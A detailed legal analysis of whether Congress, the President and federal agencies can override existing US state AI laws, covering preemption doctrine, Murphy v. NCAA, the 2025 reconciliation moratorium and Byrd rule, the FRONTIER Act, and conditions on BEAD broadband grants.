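# Can the Federal Government Override Existing State AI Laws? The Constitutional and Statutory Arguments

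## How federal law can override state AI laws already in force

Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law, either expressly or by implication. It is the usual way for the U.S. government to stop a state from enforcing a statute. Since 2025, Congress and the Trump administration have tried to use it against state laws on artificial intelligence (AI), or to get the same result by other means. States have passed many such laws. California, New York and Illinois each have a statute on how developers of the most capable AI models handle catastrophic risk. Illinois also bans the use of AI in therapy, and several states prohibit deceptive deepfakes. If the White House wants to override one of these statutes once it is in force, who in the federal government can stop the state from enforcing it, and by what act?

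### Who can preempt

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes valid federal law prevail over conflicting state law. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, follows the courts in dividing this preemption into three kinds. Express preemption occurs when Congress explicitly overrides state law in a statute. The other two kinds are implied. Field preemption occurs when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that a court infers it left no room for state regulation. Conflict preemption occurs when nobody can obey both the state and federal rules, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to do.

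Implied preemption depends on existing federal law, and there is very little federal law on AI. Ellen Goodman argued in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* (2025) that Congress had not regulated AI in substance, so it had not occupied the field and there was no federal rule for state laws to contradict. Little had changed by late 2026. The main federal moves of the preceding year were an executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed agency statement. None of these was a statute, as the trade publication Broadband Breakfast observed in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

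A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority that Congress has given it, expressly or by implication. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) on a leaked draft of Trump's order, explained that an executive order announces policy and directs federal officials. It is not a law, and a president generally cannot preempt a state statute by issuing one. A president can direct officials to take steps that may have legal force, such as filing a lawsuit, issuing a regulation or imposing a grant condition, but each step needs its own legal basis.

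Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, works indirectly. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state AI laws, and states with such laws were to lose access to leftover money in a federal broadband grant programme. Other agencies were to look for conditions to attach to their discretionary grants. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission was to issue a policy statement arguing that its ban on deceptive business practices already preempts some state AI laws. Even if a state ignores these measures, its law remains valid until a court holds otherwise.

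### What Congress can reach

Congress is in a much stronger position, because it has power over interstate commerce and most AI products cross state lines. That power also reaches far into local activity. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), which *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* cites on this point, the Supreme Court let Congress prohibit marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, reasoning that such growing collectively affects the national market. Goodman doubts that the power covers everything a broad AI bill would touch. Her example is a Tennessee law on educational AI that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools. *Raich* probably weakens that example, since Congress may consider the combined effect of all such local sales. Another of her examples, a Texas bill that would make state agencies disclose their use of AI to the public, is harder to describe as commerce.

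Under the Supremacy Clause, Congress can displace state laws already in force as readily as future ones. A displaced statute stays in the state's code, but officials and courts cannot apply it. If the federal ban on enforcement is temporary, the state can resume enforcing the statute when the ban ends.

Whether a preemption clause overrides existing state AI laws depends largely on its verb. A ban on *enacting* AI laws stops legislatures from passing new ones but leaves existing ones in force. A ban on *enforcing* them suspends existing laws and, in practice, later ones too, although a legislature could still pass a law during the ban that takes effect after it ends. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 prohibits states from both enacting and enforcing laws on airline prices, routes and services. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which supporters of a ban on state AI laws have cited as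 a model, was less restrictive. It initially lasted three years and exempted taxes on internet access that states were already enforcing before October 1998.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Because the moratorium barred enforcement, it would have covered laws already in force, with a few exceptions, including one for generally applicable laws. The Senate removed it before the bill became law, but the moratorium's wording started the main constitutional argument about federal override of state AI laws, which later drafts must address.

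### The limit in *Murphy v. NCAA*

Under the anticommandeering rule, Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not order states to pass, keep or repeal laws, or to run federal programmes. In *New York v. United States* (1992) the Supreme Court refused to let Congress make state legislatures regulate radioactive waste on federal terms. In *Printz v. United States* (1997) it refused to let Congress make state officers enforce a federal gun law. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) it held that Congress also may not forbid a state legislature to act. The federal statute in that case had barred states from authorising sports gambling without itself making such gambling a federal offence.

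That holding raised a difficulty, because many ordinary preemption clauses are worded as prohibitions on states. The Court said that a preemption provision must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress and must be best read as regulating private actors, not states. Wording alone does not decide whether a provision meets the second condition. The Airline Deregulation Act is worded as a ban on state laws, but the Court read it as giving airlines a federal right to conduct their business subject only to federal constraints. The Court found neither such a right nor any federal restriction on private actors in the gambling statute.

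The House moratorium was also worded as a ban on the states, and the bill did almost nothing to regulate AI companies. In Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium*, the law professor David S. Rubenstein argued that this made it a forbidden command to the states. He wrote that the airline statute was part of a comprehensive federal scheme for the industry, so the Court could find a federal right in it. AI has no such scheme. Rubenstein added that the right must be more than an incidental result of blocking state regulation, because otherwise any command to a state could count as preemption. Goodman reached much the same view and denied that the moratorium was preemption at all.

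The fullest reply is *Moratoria After Murphy*, a post by Yale law student Jared Riggs on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog. Riggs thinks a ban with no federal standard would be bad policy but within Congress's power. He points out that Congress can create a right without regulating anyone, as it did in the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts without setting up a regulatory scheme. He also cites the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that the Constitution bars some state laws that burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted. The Supreme Court used it in 1959 to strike down an Illinois rule on truck mudflaps with no federal rule in its place, and Riggs argues that if courts can do this, surely Congress can by statute. On this view, the moratorium would have given companies a federal right to be exempt from a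 certain class of state laws.

Riggs then considers an objection that arises only when a moratorium spares existing laws. If California bans students from using AI to write essays, and Congress then blocks new state AI laws before Montana can pass the same ban, students in Montana may do what students in California may not. It is then hard to name any conduct that Americans have a federal right to engage in. Riggs answers that the right attaches to laws rather than conduct, as it does for airlines, which remain subject to general state law on contracts and discrimination even where it affects their fares. That answer may be enough, but the House version of the moratorium avoided the objection because it would have suspended both states' laws and given every developer the same freedom everywhere. Covering existing laws made the moratorium more drastic but easier to defend on this point.

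Riggs seems to have the stronger argument that Congress need not regulate before it preempts state law. No Supreme Court decision has struck down an express preemption clause because it lacked an accompanying federal regulatory scheme. LawAI notes that the airline statute reduced federal regulation in the same areas where it barred state regulation. Hung objects that Congress offered nothing to fill the space, but much of that objection comes from field preemption, where courts look at the federal scheme to work out whether Congress meant to preempt. The House clause made that intent clear. The gambling law also differs from the moratorium because it required states to keep restrictions on private people, while the moratorium would have lifted them, and lifting a restriction looks much more like granting a right.

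The scope of the House text is harder to defend. The airline law covers only prices, routes and services, and LawAI observes that nobody would have proposed preempting every state law regulating airplanes. The Texas disclosure bill also poses a problem here. If Congress forbids Texas to enforce a rule about its own agencies, it is unclear which private party gains a right. A court might uphold the moratorium for laws on companies but refuse to apply it to laws on a state's own agencies. No court has had to decide this, because the clause never took effect.

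Rubenstein and Riggs agree more than their conclusions suggest. Rubenstein accepts that Congress could satisfy *Murphy* by explicitly granting a right to engage in some activity. Riggs advises Congress to do so, for example by making all persons immune from civil liability under the state AI laws it wants to block. They disagree mainly about whether a court should read such a right into a statute that omits it.

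### The FRONTIER Act and the word "new"

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), now before the House, mostly avoids the commandeering problem because it regulates companies directly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish transparency reports and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents. The largest of these developers would also have to hire an independent body to assess how they handle catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for penalties, which raises no commandeering problem because their participation is voluntary.

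Under Section 9(b) of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as posted by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, no state could "adopt or enforce" any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing, and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their protections for minors, and control over their own purchase and use of AI systems.

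The ordinary meaning of "new" suggests that the clause spares the California, New York and Illinois statutes, since a duty that California imposed before Congress acted is not a new obligation. The word "enforce" still has a purpose under this reading, because it stops a state from applying any law it passes later in defiance of the ban. The Supreme Court has also required Congress to speak clearly when it displaces core areas of state authority, as Hung notes. It is not very clear whether this clause covers the three well-known statutes.

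The sponsors, however, evidently meant the clause to reach existing laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes it as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which already exist. To apply the clause to them, a court would have to read "new" as "additional to the duties in this Act", which is a possible but strained reading. Section 9 gives no date for judging what is new. A summary from a sponsor's office is also weak evidence of what Congress as a whole enacted, and many judges would give it no weight against the text. The three statutes would probably survive section 9(b) as they stand, but states would probably have trouble amending them to add duties. A company could still argue conflict preemption against particular provisions.

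The clause still raises a limited *Murphy* question. The federal duties fall only on developers above the computing threshold, but section 9 defines "artificial intelligence developer" to include anyone who builds or trains a model. A smaller company would therefore be free of new state duties in the three areas without having any federal ones. Because the clause would only deregulate that company, the clause's defenders would need to rely on the airline precedent or something like Riggs's theory.

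The sponsors' earlier draft addressed existing laws much more plainly. The 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released in June 2026 as a discussion draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), would have barred states for three years from "establishing, continuing, or enforcing" laws on AI development, as quoted by the training company AI CERTs. "Continuing" can only refer to laws a state already has. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt the three state statutes on frontier developers. Trahan's office told reporters that it would also displace a California law on disclosing training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's own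 duties largely mirrored the state laws. This made the express ban more important, because conflict preemption gives a company little help when it can comply with both sets of rules.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed a different test, which she calls "floor preemption". The federal bill would override state laws that are less protective than it is and leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast, which reported the proposal, asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective. That could be difficult to decide for a statute that is stricter than the federal bill on incident reporting but looser on audits. The age of a state law would not matter. Whether California's statute or an amendment to it survived would depend on its contents.

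None of these texts has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the FRONTIER Act after 23 July, when the House referred it to two committees. By late November, its sponsors were rewriting it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Any successor will start in a House with a Democratic majority.

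## The 2025 budget-bill moratorium and the Byrd rule

The House put its moratorium in a budget bill because an ordinary bill would almost certainly have failed in the Senate. Senators can block most legislation by refusing to end debate (a filibuster), and it takes 60 votes to stop them. Republicans held only 53 seats in 2025, as CFO Dive noted. Budget reconciliation, a procedure created by the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, limits Senate debate to 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass the bill, but the bill can only address taxes and spending.

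### How the Byrd rule works

Senator Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, proposed the rule in 1985, complaining that a reconciliation bill before the Senate contained 122 items that did not belong in it. The Senate adopted his amendment 96–0, and Congress made the rule permanent in 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022).

The Senate settles most Byrd rule disputes before a bill reaches the floor. The parliamentarian, a non-partisan adviser on procedure, hears both parties argue over doubtful provisions, and the majority usually removes or rewrites whatever she finds "extraneous", the rule's term for matter that does not belong. If a doubtful provision stays in, any senator can formally object by raising a point of order. The presiding officer then rules on it, normally following the parliamentarian's advice. If the objection succeeds,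 the provision drops out, the rest of the bill goes forward, and nobody may offer the same provision again as a floor amendment. Its supporters need 60 votes to waive the rule or overturn the ruling, the same threshold that reconciliation lets a bill avoid. The Congressional Research Service counted 69 waiver motions up to 2022, of which the Senate rejected 60.

The statute, *Extraneous matter in reconciliation legislation* in the US Code (2020), gives six definitions of extraneous matter, two of which mattered for the moratorium. A provision is extraneous if it does not change federal spending or revenue, although a change in the "terms and conditions" on which the government spends money can count as a change in spending. It is also extraneous if its budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its non-budgetary parts. The statute has no formula for what is incidental, so a provision with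 a large budgetary effect can still be extraneous if its main purpose is to change policy.

### The House text

In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's 2025 text, the moratorium was in a section that also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI and other automation. The House passed the whole bill 215 to 214 on 22 May 2025, after its drafters added an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

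The moratorium did not change federal spending, though the appropriation clearly did. States would have received none of the money, and Commerce could have bought the same software whether or not California enforced its AI laws. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator John Cornyn, a senior Republican from Texas, said he did not know whether the moratorium would pass the Byrd rule.

In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, published in Lawfare on 30 May 2025, the law professor Gabriel Weil accepted that state AI laws might affect the federal budget indirectly, perhaps by changing what agencies pay for AI products. But he thought any such effect was remote and incidental to the moratorium's purpose. He also rejected the argument that the moratorium was a necessary term or condition of the $500 million, because he found it hard to believe that updating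 one department's computers required ten years without state AI regulation.

Weil relied on two pieces of advice the parliamentarian gave in 2021, when Democrats controlled the Senate. The parliamentarian advised that a higher federal minimum wage was extraneous, even though the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had estimated that it would substantially affect the budget. She gave the same advice about granting legal status or work permits to certain undocumented immigrants, reportedly because the policy change outweighed the budgetary effects. Democrats accepted both decisions. The minimum-wage decision is especially hard for the moratorium's defenders to answer, because raising wages would have directly changed federal payrolls and benefit spending, while the moratorium's effects were mostly speculative.

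Weil saw few ways for Republicans to get around this. They could hope that no senator would object, but Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already attacked the provision. They could pressure the parliamentarian or replace her, but several senior Republicans had promised to protect her independence. Senate rules also allow the presiding officer to ignore her advice and a simple majority to set aside any appeal, but Majority Leader John Thune had called overruling her on other parts of the budget bill "totally akin to killing the filibuster".

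Weil was probably right about the House text, though the parliamentarian seems never to have advised on that version. Six days later, Senate Republicans took an option that Weil had not listed and rewrote the moratorium as a condition on a grant.

### The Senate's grant condition

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, released the new version on 5 June. It added $500 million for AI infrastructure to BEAD, the federal broadband grant programme for states, and made a state's eligibility depend on pausing its AI regulation, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, replied that this draft was still a free-standing ban, because the moratorium never referred to the funding clauses just before it.

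A further revision made the link explicit by applying the moratorium, now called a "temporary pause", to states for which the government committed BEAD money after the bill became law. On Saturday 21 June the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that the provision complied with the Byrd rule. Lawyers at Covington called this a surprise on the firm's blog, Inside Global Tech. They explained that tying the restriction to federal money had made a favourable opinion easier to get, and that the House's blanket ban would probably have broken the rule.

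The rewrite also weakened the moratorium, at least as Cruz described it. The House text would have suspended existing AI laws in every state, but under a true grant condition, California could have turned down its share of the $500 million and kept enforcing its laws.

### Whether the full $42.45 billion was at risk

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, disputed that account. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she argued that the new text would let Commerce hold up or take back the original $42.45 billion in BEAD money. The government had already "obligated" this money, meaning it had legally committed it to particular states, but the states had not yet passed it on to the companies that would build the networks.

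Cantwell's argument depended on two clauses. The first barred committing money available under "this section" to any state or subrecipient that did not comply with the pause. "This section" meant the whole BEAD statute, so Cantwell read the clause as freezing payments to network builders. The second clause let Commerce "deobligate", or withdraw, grants from states that did not comply. Commerce could then offer the money again with the pause attached. Her example was Utah, which had $317 million in BEAD funding and a law requiring businesses to disclose when consumers are dealing with generative AI. On her reading, Utah could lose the $317 million even if it never asked for the new funds.

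Cruz replied that the pause was voluntary. According to his committee's one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, the conditions applied "if - and only if" a state chose to take some of the $500 million. His office added that all the original BEAD money was already obligated and that the CBO had confirmed that the provision reached only the new funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", which is hard to reconcile with a programme that any state could decline.

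In *The AI Moratorium* (2025), Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI took a position between those of the two senators. They agreed with Cruz that one of the funding clauses covered only money obligated after the bill became law. But the withdrawal clause had no such limit. It applied to any "grant funds" awarded to a state that was breaking the pause, whatever their source or date. A state that accepted even a little of the new money and later broke the pause by mistake could therefore lose its entire BEAD grant. States that refused the new money faced a smaller risk. If Commerce withdrew their old funding for some other reason, such as poor performance or waste, they would have to accept the pause to get it back.

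This reading fits the text better than either senator's. It also shows the limits of Cruz's reply, because a state's freedom to refuse the new money does not determine how much it risks by accepting. Once $25 million was set aside for negotiating bulk purchasing contracts, the new fund averaged less than $10 million per state. Utah would have risked $317 million to get roughly that amount. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025), Cruz's office was itself arguing by 30 June that states could have BEAD funding rescinded only if they took the extra money, which is close to what Bullock and Arnold had described.

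### Lawsuits by private companies

In a memo of 26 June, which LawAI later published as *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), Arnold and Bullock identified two defects. One was the exposure of existing BEAD money. The other was that AI companies could probably enforce the pause themselves. The central clause provided that no state receiving the money "may enforce" its AI laws. It did not mention the Commerce Department, and nothing in the bill made the loss of funding the only penalty. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court had let airlines rely on similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act to stop states from enforcing preempted laws. A company expecting a state to sue could ask a federal court to declare that the state could not apply its AI law. If the state had already sued, the company could use the pause as a defence.

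Arnold and Bullock thought that giving outside companies a right to sue broke the Byrd rule. The terms of a grant can include a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws and Commerce's right to withdraw the money if the state breaks that promise. They argued that the companies' right to sue is different because the companies are not parties to the grant and might sue long after the state had received it. They suggested an amendment making loss of the new funding the only penalty.

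Arnold and Bullock, like Weil, wrote that the moratorium had to be a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. Their argument depends heavily on the word "necessary", but the statute refers only to "terms and conditions". The stricter wording presumably comes from Senate practice, so it is hard to know how much weight the parliamentarian would have given it. She does not appear to have ruled on the point.

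Private enforcement would have mattered a great deal to states with AI laws already in force. If losing money were the only penalty, a state could give up the grant and start enforcing its AI laws again. But the clause barred enforcement for ten years by any state that had received the money, so if companies could sue, giving up the grant might not be enough, and the condition would have worked much like preemption for that state.

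### The second review and the vote

The parliamentarian reopened her review in the last week of June. On 26 June Bloomberg reported that she had told Cruz the provision might break the rule and advised him to rewrite it, according to the Center for American Progress in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). The next day Senate Democrats announced her new advice that the pause could stay in the bill if its conditions applied "only" to the new $500 million. Axios quoted their release in *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*. Cruz said "the issue is settled" in a Senate Commerce Committee statement.

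The Center for American Progress found that a new draft, released the same day, addressed nearly all its concerns about existing BEAD money, but Arnold and Bullock still considered both of their objections relevant on the afternoon of 30 June. Broadband Breakfast also read the text at that time as letting Commerce withdraw a state's older funding if the state took new money and broke the pause. If that reading was correct, the draft arguably still did not follow the parliamentarian's advice, because the penalty extended well beyond the $500 million.

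By then Cruz was mostly trying to hold on to Republican votes. He agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium, to cut it from ten years to five. The deal would also have let states enforce laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Cantwell objected that the new wording would let Lutnick make states take the $500 million as part of their broadband plans, which Cruz's office denied. The deal then collapsed, and Blackburn and Cantwell sponsored an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July, as Reason reported in *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

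The Byrd rule therefore shaped the moratorium but did not cause its removal. Senators struck the moratorium with an ordinary amendment, which needed only a simple majority.

Both parties described the parliamentarian's advice as addressing whether the pause was budgetary enough for a reconciliation bill, so her approval did not show that the condition was constitutional. Whether Congress may require states to stop enforcing their AI laws in return for a grant is a Spending Clause question, and the amount of money at risk matters there too. If no senator had objected to the House version and it had become law, a court would almost certainly not have struck it down for violating the Byrd rule, because the rule operates through objections on the Senate floor. A state would have needed a constitutional argument, such as one based on the anticommandeering rule.

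Republicans were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but no reconciliation bill in 2026 appears to have revived the idea. The main proposals of 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and the FRONTIER Act, were ordinary legislation, so the Byrd rule does not apply to them but they can be filibustered. Republicans will find reconciliation much harder to use from January 2027, since a Democratic House would have to pass the same bill.

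## Withholding broadband money from states with AI laws

Five months after the Senate dropped Cruz's grant condition, Trump told the Commerce Department to impose one without new legislation. Section 5(a) of his December 2025 executive order targets about $21 billion that Congress provided for the states in 2021 through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. The plan depends on what the BEAD statute lets officials do.

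### How BEAD distributes money

A formula in the U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment* divides BEAD's $42.45 billion among the states. Every state starts with $100 million. A tenth of the total is divided according to how many unserved homes and businesses each state has in areas where construction is expensive, and the rest according to each state's share of all unserved locations in the country.

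A state cannot draw on its share until the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, approves its plans. Subsection (e) of the statute requires that "the use of funds proposed" be in the public interest, further the purposes of the Act, and comply with the list of permitted uses in subsection (f). That list covers building networks, connecting institutions such as schools and libraries, mapping and planning, wiring apartment buildings, and helping people get online. It ends with "any use determined necessary" by the head of NTIA to further the programme's goals. If NTIA rejects a plan, the state may submit it again. Money that a state fails to use goes to other states under the same formula.

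The $21 billion surplus, about half of BEAD's money, came largely from a restructuring in June 2025, which the administration called the "Benefit of the Bargain". NTIA threw out the three final plans it had already approved and made every state choose its network builders again. States now had to take the lowest bid, according to StateScoop's *NTIA delays releasing guidance on how states can use ‘nondeployment’ BEAD funds* (2026). NTIA also dropped the Biden administration's preference for fibre, which helped satellite and wireless companies compete, and withdrew its approval for "non-deployment" spending, such as digital literacy classes and workforce training.

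### What section 5 of the order requires

The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave Commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. It gave NTIA the same 90 days to issue a policy notice making states with listed laws "ineligible for non-deployment funds, to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". NTIA must also explain in the notice how differing state AI laws threaten the networks BEAD funds. The theory is that AI applications need fast connections and so give people a reason to buy broadband. State laws that hold back AI would therefore reduce demand for those networks.

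This theory is hard to apply to the best-known state laws. California's statute on frontier developers governs companies whose models people use in every state. If it reduced demand for AI, it would reduce it in Ohio as well as in California, and withholding California's money would not help networks in Ohio.

Section 5(b) requires other agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state with an existing AI law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. Section 5(a) has no such option, so a state with a listed law would apparently have to repeal or amend it, or persuade Commerce to take it off the list. The legality of a section 5(b) condition will depend on the grant, and Bullock expects that agencies could reasonably attach one to some discretionary grants but not to others.

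### Whether the BEAD statute allows the condition

In *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, McGrail (2026) argues that the statute gives NTIA no such power. McGrail is a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and previously advised the deputy secretary of commerce. His Lawfare article begins with the three tests in subsection (e). He reads "public interest" alongside the list of connectivity projects in subsection (f) and concludes that NTIA may judge a state's spending plan but not its other laws.

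The administration has not yet defended its reading in court. Its lawyers could argue that the public interest test is separate from the list of permitted uses, so it must require something more than being on that list. That is a fair point, but the test still applies to the proposed use of the money. If two states propose identical digital literacy classes and only one has a listed AI law, it is hard to see how the classes could be in the public interest in one state but not the other.

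McGrail also relies on the formula in subsection (c). NTIA can reject a plan because it costs too much or uses inadequate technology. If NTIA could also deny a state its share altogether, it could override Congress's formula, and the rule on redistributing unused money would have little purpose. The administration's best answer is that subsection (c) makes each share "subject to approval", so Congress expected that some states might lose money. But the statute lets a state correct a rejected plan, and no correction to a spending plan would satisfy section 5(a).

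NTIA's approval of the states' final plans has strengthened the states' position on this point. In late August 2026 the agency announced that it had approved every state's plan, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Under subsection (e), once NTIA approves a final plan, it "shall make available" the rest of the state's allocation. The administration could argue that it approved only the plans for building networks and that any other spending needs separate approval. The clause contains no such exception, though a court might accept one if a state's plan left the rest of its money unassigned.

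The catch-all at the end of subsection (f) refers to uses that the head of NTIA finds "necessary", which sounds like broad discretion. But McGrail argues that courts normally interpret a catch-all in light of the items before it, which here concern connectivity. More simply, subsection (f) lists what states may buy with the money, and a state AI law is not a purchase. The administration might do better with subsection (i), which the order does not cite. It lets NTIA issue regulations and guidance that are "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the programme. But NTIA would still have to show that discouraging state AI laws is part of carrying out a broadband programme.

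McGrail also objects that the administration's theory has no limiting principle. Cryptocurrency runs on broadband too, so under the same theory NTIA could withhold money from states that regulate it strictly. The administration could reply that AI affects network demand far more, and that NTIA would need evidence of a substantial effect before adding a condition. That limit would be sensible, but it isn't in the statute.

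### If the statute is ambiguous

If a court finds the text unclear, McGrail thinks three rules of interpretation should decide the case in the states' favor. The first is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to decide matters of "vast economic and political significance". NTIA would use $21 billion to influence a national dispute over AI regulation, under a statute that never mentions AI. McGrail accepts that courts have applied the doctrine mainly to regulations, and the administration could argue that a grant is different because states can refuse it. That argument is weaker since *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), in which the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to student loan cancellation and declined to exempt government benefits.

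The other two are clear-statement rules, which require Congress to use plain words before a court will find certain powers in a statute. The rule for grants requires Congress to state any condition "unambiguously", so that states know what they are accepting. NTIA's notice would presumably set out the AI condition before any state took the money, but McGrail explains that states must also be able to find the condition in the statute or in rules that the statute clearly authorises.

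The last rule applies when federal law displaces traditional state authority over areas such as consumer protection. The administration has a better reply to this rule, because a state that refuses the money can keep enforcing its law, and a court might therefore find that the condition does not displace state authority. The states don't need this rule if they win on the grant rule, which fits their case more closely. McGrail is probably right that the states would win on the statute if a court reached the question.

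### The *Dole* tests

Even if the statute allowed a condition, that condition would have to satisfy the Spending Clause, which gives Congress the power to attach conditions to grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21 and set out limits that courts still apply. A condition must serve the general welfare, give states clear notice, relate to the federal interest in the programme, and neither violate another part of the Constitution nor coerce the states.

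The general welfare test is easy to meet, because courts defer heavily to Congress on it and promoting AI innovation plausibly qualifies. The notice test largely raises the same question as the statutory dispute, which is whether Congress clearly authorised the condition. McGrail finds relatedness a closer question, but he expects courts to decide it the same way as the statutory dispute. A judge who accepts that AI drives demand for broadband will probably also accept that AI laws relate to a broadband grant.

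A funding condition may not violate another part of the Constitution, so the federal government cannot pay states to act unconstitutionally. This requirement probably will not help the states, because a state can repeal an AI law or stop enforcing it without violating anyone's constitutional rights. McGrail reserves judgement on this point until NTIA issues its notice.

The main precedent on coercion is *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), in which the Court rejected a threat to withdraw states' existing Medicaid money if they refused to expand the programme. That money made up over 10% of a state's budget. McGrail calculates that under section 5(a) even the most exposed states would lose only about 2 to 3% of a year's spending. West Virginia's non-deployment funds are roughly $570 million, or about 2.8% of its $20.4 billion budget. Medicaid money also arrives every year, while West Virginia would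 lose the BEAD money only once. In *Dole*, the state risked less than half of one per cent of its budget. West Virginia's loss would fall between the two cases, but considerably closer to *Dole*.

Bullock, by contrast, called the plan "arguably" coercive. He wrote the day after the draft order leaked and did not analyze any state's budget, and McGrail's figures make the claim look weak for BEAD alone. The claim could be stronger if agencies also used section 5(b). Bullock puts federal grants to state and local governments at about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. A state that faced the same AI condition on many grants at once could lose far more than 2.8% of its budget, and a court would have to decide whether to add the losses together.

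### Conditions written by Congress, and money already awarded

Congress could remove most of these objections by writing the condition itself, as the Senate tried in 2025. Nobody could then argue that NTIA lacked authority, and the major questions doctrine would not apply. Plain wording would also give states notice. The condition would still have to pass the tests for relatedness and coercion. Relatedness would be easier to show for the Senate's $500 million in AI infrastructure money than for digital literacy classes.

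States could again object to a lack of notice if Congress applied a new condition to money they had already accepted. In *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court said that Congress may not surprise states with conditions after they have joined a programme. The Senate text partly avoided this problem, at least on LawAI's reading, because a state risked its older BEAD grant only if it chose to take new money. But coercion would have been a more serious issue for that older, much larger grant.

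An agency has even less room to change the terms afterwards. Subsection (g) of the BEAD statute lets NTIA take back a grant if a state breaks certain rules on distributing it, performs poorly, or spends wastefully or fraudulently. The list does not include having an AI law, though the subsection preserves any "other authority" NTIA may have. Courts have recently ruled against agencies in similar disputes. A federal judge in Massachusetts held that a standard termination clause does not let agencies cancel grants because their priorities have changed, and the government is appealing, according to Law360's *Feds Want Grant Ruling Foiling Priorities Stayed For Appeal*.

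On 13 November 2026 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, stopped the Transportation Department from withholding more than $73 million in highway money over licences for immigrant truck drivers. The department had tried to enforce a requirement that was not in its regulations at the time (Rahman, 2026, *Trump admin dealt legal blow over immigrant truckers*).

These limits protect the $21 billion only if that money counts as already awarded. NTIA allocated it to the states in 2023 but approved only some of the spending, and later withdrew much of that approval. Bullock describes the funds as previously awarded. The states could also quote Cruz's office, which in 2025 said the same about all the original BEAD money.

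### Getting into court

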